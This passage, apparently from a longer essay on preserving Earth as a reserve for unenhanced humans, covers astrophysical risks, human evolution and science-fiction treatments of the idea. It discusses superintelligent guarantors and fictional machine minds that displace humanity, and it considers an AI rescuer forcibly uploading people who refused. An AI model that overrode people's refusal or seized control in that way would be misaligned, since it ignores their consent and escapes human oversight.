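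The planets' sensitivity to small changes might help a guarantor protect them. In 1994 Laskar steered a simulated Mercury toward a collision with Venus over 13 rounds, in each of which he tried shifts of 15 metres and kept the most harmful one. A guarantor that could measure and predict the orbits well enough might use similarly small pushes to keep the planets apart, but an enemy willing to wait a very long time could use them to cause a collision.

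A nearby supernova (an exploding star) is more likely than any of these collisions. Suppose the Milky Way has two supernovas a century, spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick. One would then occur within 30 light-years of Earth about every 3.5 billion years, which gives a 25% chance of one in the next billion years. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because supernovas cluster in spiral arms. Radiation from that distance could destroy much of the ozone layer and cause a mass extinction, though people with shelters and protected crops would probably survive. Astronomers know of no star within 30 light-years that is about to explode.

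### More than a border guard

If everyone leaves Earth alone, the reserve will end. A guarantor with orders to keep everything out might bring that end sooner by treating Korycansky's icy bodies as an attack. It would need a goal more like "keep Earth habitable", which would give it much more to decide. For example, people in Canada and Bangladesh might disagree about how much sunlight a shade should let through.

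Residents could reduce their dependence by running the shade themselves. They would have hundreds of millions of years to learn how, and the project needs no superintelligence. But if the border lay just above the atmosphere, they would need the right to build 1.5 million kilometres beyond it, and a space industry that their own rules might forbid. Moving Earth or lifting matter from the Sun would be harder to control from inside a narrow reserve, because others might own Jupiter and the Sun. An error of a few thousand kilometres in steering the icy bodies could also destroy Earth.

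A guarantor might prefer to evacuate people and abandon Earth. Scoggins and Kipping estimate that sending 10 billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 4.5 × 10²⁹ joules, about 20 minutes of the Sun's output. Korycansky and colleagues' figures imply that steering an object past Earth a million times would take about 10²⁹ joules, or four minutes of that output. Saving energy would therefore be a poor reason to abandon Earth, though evacuation would avoid a million chances of a collision. If the founders care about Earth itself as well as its people, they need to include preserving the planet in the guarantor's goals.

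### Would the residents still be human?

Evolution would change the residents long before the Sun forced them to act. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the next supercontinent is about 250 million years away, more than 800 times as long. The ancestors of people, whales and bats were not yet mammals 250 million years ago.

Even a slight advantage can transform a population in much less time. If each copy of a gene variant gave people 1% more surviving children, the variant would go from 0.1% to 99.9% of copies of the gene in about 1,400 generations, or roughly 40,000 years. Medicine wouldn't stop natural selection. If hardly anyone died young, traits that make people want large families might spread instead. Strict birth quotas would weaken this effect, but every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and harmful ones would build up if nearly everyone had the same number of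 children. To stay as they are, residents might have to edit their children's genes, which a rule against altering humans could forbid.

The reserve's founders would have to say whether residents qualify by descent or by resemblance to people today. Under a descent rule, everyone born to unaltered parents could stay, even if the population eventually lost the ability to speak. A resemblance rule could exclude someone born 500,000 years from now even if nobody in their family had ever altered a gene.

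As people change, someone has to decide who still counts as human under the reserve's rule. If residents decide, each generation will probably count its own children as human, and the definition will drift with the population. A guarantor could instead compare newborns with genetic records from the founders' time, but it could keep the population close to the original only by controlling which genes parents pass on.

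## How has science fiction depicted an Earth left to unenhanced humans?

A novelist writing about an Earth reserve has to decide details that a philosopher can leave open, such as what the residents do all day and what they say to a visitor from outside. Fiction can therefore show how a reserve might feel to live in and how it might fail. Fictional failures are not evidence that a real reserve would fail, because novels usually need conflict to hold a reader's interest. Stories still influence the debate. The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* observes that the basic intuitions in writing about superintelligence are "surprisingly reliant on science fiction".

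### *Diaspora*: a rescue that looks like an attack

Greg Egan set *Diaspora* (1997) in the late 30th century. Many people are software and live in polises, communities that run on computers around the Solar System. One polis, Konishi, lies deep under Siberia. Other software minds, the gleisners, have robot bodies and live in space. People with biological bodies, called fleshers, have the surface of Earth.

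Only some of Egan's fleshers are unenhanced. "Statics" keep roughly the genes of their ancestors, while "exuberants" have altered themselves, some to live in the sea. The dream apes descend from people who gave up their capacity for language. These groups have become so different that another group, the bridgers, makes small changes to its own members so that neighbouring kinds of human can still understand each other.

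In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, no one enforces the separation between biological humans and digital minds. The gleisners, who are digital minds in robot bodies, stay in space, and the polises, which are communities of digital minds running on computers, have little use for Earth's surface. This leaves the planet to the fleshers, who have biological bodies and get very little attention from the other groups.

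Then two neutron stars that astronomers expected to orbit each other for another seven million years begin to collide. Karpal, a gleisner astronomer, works out that a burst of gamma rays will reach Earth in four days. According to Danny Reviews, two citizens of Konishi activate abandoned gleisner robots and go to warn the fleshers. They urge a conference of fleshers to move into the polises, or at least take shelter. Uploading would be quick, because nanomachines the size of viruses can record the brain while taking the body apart.

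Many fleshers don't believe the visitors' warning or don't grasp how urgent it is. A static diplomat stirs up fear that the visitors have come to upload everyone by force. The burst arrives soon after the conference and causes a mass extinction. The polises survive, including the one under Siberia, which doesn't depend on crops or the ozone layer.

The fleshers' suspicion is mistaken but understandable. Strangers have told them that a danger once expected in seven million years will arrive in four days, and that they can escape it by becoming like the strangers. The machines they are offered would also make an excellent weapon. The fleshers have no time to check any of this, and little experience with the polises that might have helped them judge whom to believe. Taking shelter would require much less trust than uploading, but people who suspect a trick tend to reject all the advice that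 comes with it.

One of the polises later sends copies of itself to other stars to find out why the physicists were so wrong. Its citizens learn that a far larger burst from the centre of the galaxy will eventually threaten everything in the Milky Way, so even Bostrom's galaxy-sized preserve would not be safe in Egan's universe.

### *Accelerando*: an Earth preserved for now

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), humans keep Earth for a few decades and then lose it. In the 2050s, a group of energy brokers breaks up Mercury to build computers, and self-aware corporations displace humans as the most capable minds in the Solar System. Billions of people refuse to upload. By the 2070s, Venus, Mars and the Moon are being broken up too. Only Earth is intact, "preserved for now like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park".

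No treaty protects Earth. About ten years later, a half-built swarm of computers has darkened the sky, and plants are dying for lack of light. The minds near the Sun, whom humans call the Vile Offspring, will soon want the planet to fill a gap in the swarm. They are less hostile to humans than earlier generations of machines were, but much stranger, and they may not remember that humans exist.

Refugees move to Saturn, where enormous balloons hold up floating continents that will eventually have nearly a hundred times Earth's surface area. This second reserve is more generous than the first, and its city gives everyone free food, air, power, housing and monster trucks. Newcomers read in an orientation guide that their society is richer than any they have heard of but still a "poverty-stricken backwater" beside its neighbours. To join the neighbours' economy, they would need brain surgery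 that would leave them no longer human. The law forbids anyone to found a limited company, which is understandable given what companies have become. Moravec, by contrast, had expected companies to pay for humanity's retirement.

The city's protector is Aineko, a superintelligence that began as a robot cat. Its official task is to defend minds of roughly human ability against outside aggression. According to the guide, it "chooses to associate" with them, and the residents cannot make it continue.

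Stross also shows the divide within a family. Pamela, a grandmother, refuses to upload, keep backups or have the gene therapy that would stop her ageing. She thinks wanting to live forever is immoral because the old have a duty to make way. Her grandson Sirhan, who has lived through several hundred simulated childhoods, struggles to understand why anyone would choose to grow old. Pamela dies saving the others, and her daughter Amber, who has fought with her for decades, can't quite believe she is gone.

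The Vile Offspring then reconstruct dead people from historical records and transmit them to Saturn, the second reserve, where charities give them bodies. The newcomers can register as citizens within hours and then vote. Arrivals rise from about a thousand a day to about one a second, a rate at which they would outnumber Saturn's six million people in ten weeks. One character wonders whether the Vile Offspring are rigging an election by adding voters. The city could leave the newcomers in storage, but its social contract rests on the principle that less capable minds deserve consideration. If the city abandons that principle for people weaker than its own citizens, it can hardly appeal to the same principle when dealing with the Vile Offspring.

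The election is about how to escape. Amber wants to build a starship at once. Her opponents would rather stay until the Vile Offspring come for Saturn, then retreat to the comets. Her father Manfred thinks running away only postpones the problem, because people who take their technology with them will eventually build the same kind of minds again.

In *Survivor*, the last chapter of Stross's (2005) novel, the humans have escaped and live around cold, dim stars about 180 years later, with the Solar System "off-limits to meatbodies". One settlement, New Japan, is a spinning cylinder about 11 light-years from the remains of Earth. Its designers knew the original Japan only from recordings and relied heavily on anime. Manni, a seven-year-old boy, plays there with a spear in two of his three hands, and machines can rebuild his body in a minute if the game goes badly. He would probably not be allowed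 into a reserve with strict rules about enhancement.

Stross's explanation for the settlers' survival conflicts with most proposals for an Earth reserve. Amber suggests that the fastest minds stay close to home because the speed of light would cut them off from the others if they left. If she is right, space near the Sun is the most valuable, and Earth is a bad place to keep humans. They would be safer between the stars, where nobody else wants to live. But a machine civilization could send out copies that it doesn't need to talk to, and Stross mentions intelligences the size of galaxies, so some have evidently spread. The settlers may only have chosen a place that machines will take later.

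Readers disagree about how grim *Accelerando* is. The forum post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* offers the novel to people who expect a balance of power to keep something like an ordinary economy going, although its author considers that future unlikely. Stross, commenting online as cstross, warned people never to believe that the book is optimistic about technology, since by the end "our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories.

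### *The Rapture of the Nerds*: trial by jury

*Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, treats the Earth reserve as farce. About a billion people live on Earth. Uploads and other digital minds have dismantled the other planets and moons to make a cloud of computers that hides the Sun, except for one beam of light that follows Earth around its orbit. Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence would leave such a gap.

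People in the preserve still have advanced technology. In the opening scene Huw, a Welshman who distrusts technology, wakes in a bathroom that was a different room when he fell asleep. The house rearranges itself because his host subscribes to new designs. Anyone who wants more can upload and join the cloud.

Most minds in the cloud leave Earth alone, but some send it designs for inventions that could ruin an industry or a religion overnight. Someone on Earth is always willing to build one, so randomly chosen juries decide which inventions to allow, and Huw serves on one of these juries.

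These juries have the difficult job of keeping harmful ideas out. Twelve people have to judge a device designed by a much cleverer mind, which may have tailored it to them. Even juries that are right 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred ruinous devices in a row.

The larger threat comes from uploads who want to take Earth apart for its matter. No outside guarantor can overrule them, so Earth's survival depends on an argument inside the cloud. Huw, who never wanted to upload, ends up there and has to take part in it. Residents who refused on principle to enter the cloud would have nobody to speak for them where the decision is made. A reserve might avoid this by keeping permanent representatives in the cloud, but after a few years among much faster minds, they might have little in common with the people who sent them.

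### Human guards and forgotten keepers

The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) traces the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" to Ken MacLeod, whose novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) has humans standing guard against uploaded minds. Earth and the inner planets belong to people who live very long lives but still have biological bodies, while uploads have taken over Jupiter. The uploads broadcast computer viruses so destructive that humans have largely gone back to mechanical computers. An elite human force keeps watch from Jupiter's moons. The narrator, one of the guards, doesn't believe uploads have feelings, and the humans finally destroy them by steering comets into Jupiter.

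In *Ilium* (2003), Dan Simmons describes an Earth whose residents have forgotten why their society exists. These "old-style humans" live for exactly a hundred years in perfect health. Machines feed and guard them, and they travel instantly from one party to the next. Hardly any can read. They believe that at a hundred they will join the post-humans, their enhanced cousins, in rings of cities above the planet. A few get there and find that the cities are dead and that a monster called Caliban is eating the people who arrive on their hundredth birthday. When these visitors destroy the place, the machines that served everyone on Earth stop working. In the sequel, *Olympos* (2005), the machines that guarded the humans become their enemies.

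Simmons depicts a civilization of friendly robots elsewhere in the Solar System. The robots, called moravecs after Hans Moravec, love Shakespeare and Proust and worry about Earth more than the absent post-humans do.

### What the stories have in common

| Novel | Who lives inside | Who enforces the border | What residents receive | What breaks the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diaspora* | Fleshers, both altered and unaltered | Nobody; the others stay away | Earth's surface | A gamma-ray burst, and distrust of the rescuers |
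| *Accelerando* | People who refuse to upload, then refugees on Saturn | Nobody on Earth; Aineko on Saturn | Earth for a few decades, then free necessities | The swarm's shade and its need for matter |
| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | About a billion people | Juries on Earth; restraint in the cloud | A beam of sunlight and some advanced technology | Dangerous inventions, and uploads who want Earth's matter |
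| *The Cassini Division* | Long-lived humans | A human army | Earth and the inner planets | The humans attack first |
| *Ilium* | "Old-style" humans | Machines that post-humans left behind | A century of health and leisure | The residents discover the truth and the machines fail |

In all five novels, the residents have no guarantee of safety that they can check. They are usually safe because someone stronger is indifferent, fond of them or busy elsewhere. None of the novels includes a superintelligence built to guard Earth. Aineko comes closest, but it has its own plans, and when it arrives in New Japan, Sirhan is terrified that it has come to collect on an old bargain. Readers can therefore learn more from these novels about what happens when people neglect the question of who will guarantee the residents' safety than about whether a good guarantor would work.

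Hardly anyone in these stories hates the residents of Earth. They are endangered when a star collapses or a swarm grows until it blocks the light. Non-fiction writers have covered the second danger well, but Stross adds a deadline for the machines. The usual argument for sparing Earth is that it is tiny compared with billions of galaxies. His machines compare it with the matter they can get this decade, and the giant planets will take them centuries or longer to dismantle. Earth has about as much mass as Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon combined, so leaving it alone would halve the supply of rock from the inner planets. A promise to spare Earth would be hardest to keep in those early years, when the machines had used up the easily available material and hadn't yet reached other stars.

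The usual rule of admitting only biological humans stops digital minds from copying themselves into a majority, but Stross's flood of reconstructed people shows that it doesn't help if outsiders can manufacture biological humans. The newcomers on Saturn have living bodies and ordinary human minds. Most are frightened, and none of them has done anything wrong. A reserve could admit only people with a parent born inside it, but it would then have to refuse people who are human in every respect and have nowhere else to go. It could also admit them slowly, or let them live there without a vote for a generation. Any of these rules would be much easier to write before large numbers of people arrive.

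Egan's conference raises a problem that non-fiction writers discuss even less. Their proposals concentrate on keeping digital minds out, but residents may one day need to let them in at four days' notice. The stricter the border, the less experience the two sides will have of trusting each other. A guarantor could reduce the danger by building shelters in advance that residents could inspect and use without uploading. Regular joint work, such as tracking asteroids, would also give residents a record of past warnings to judge a new one by. Even so, a rescuer might have to decide whether to save people who had clearly refused. If it uploaded them by force, it would prove the static diplomat right and give later generations good reason to fear the next warning.

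Simmons suggests a slower way for trust to fail. His old-style humans trust their keepers so completely that nobody notices when the keepers are gone. Even perfectly preserved founding documents are useless to residents who have never had a reason to read them. Comfort makes such inattention more likely, since people who get food and medicine without effort have little need to know where either comes from. Residents could insist on growing some of their own food and on sending inspectors to whatever guards them every few years, even if both seem pointless for centuries at a time.

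MacLeod's comets illustrate the threat that humans could pose to digital minds. Writers on an Earth reserve mostly ask what digital minds might do to humans, and de Garis is unusual in expecting humans to strike first. The first digital settlements will probably be small, and for a while people on Earth may be able to destroy them. Someone who thinks uploads feel nothing would see this as a sensible precaution, but if they are wrong, they would be killing a great many people. Digital minds might therefore want a guarantee before they agree to leave Earth alone, such as a ban on weapons that can reach them. Residents of the reserve would then have to accept inspectors on Earth as well as send their own into space.
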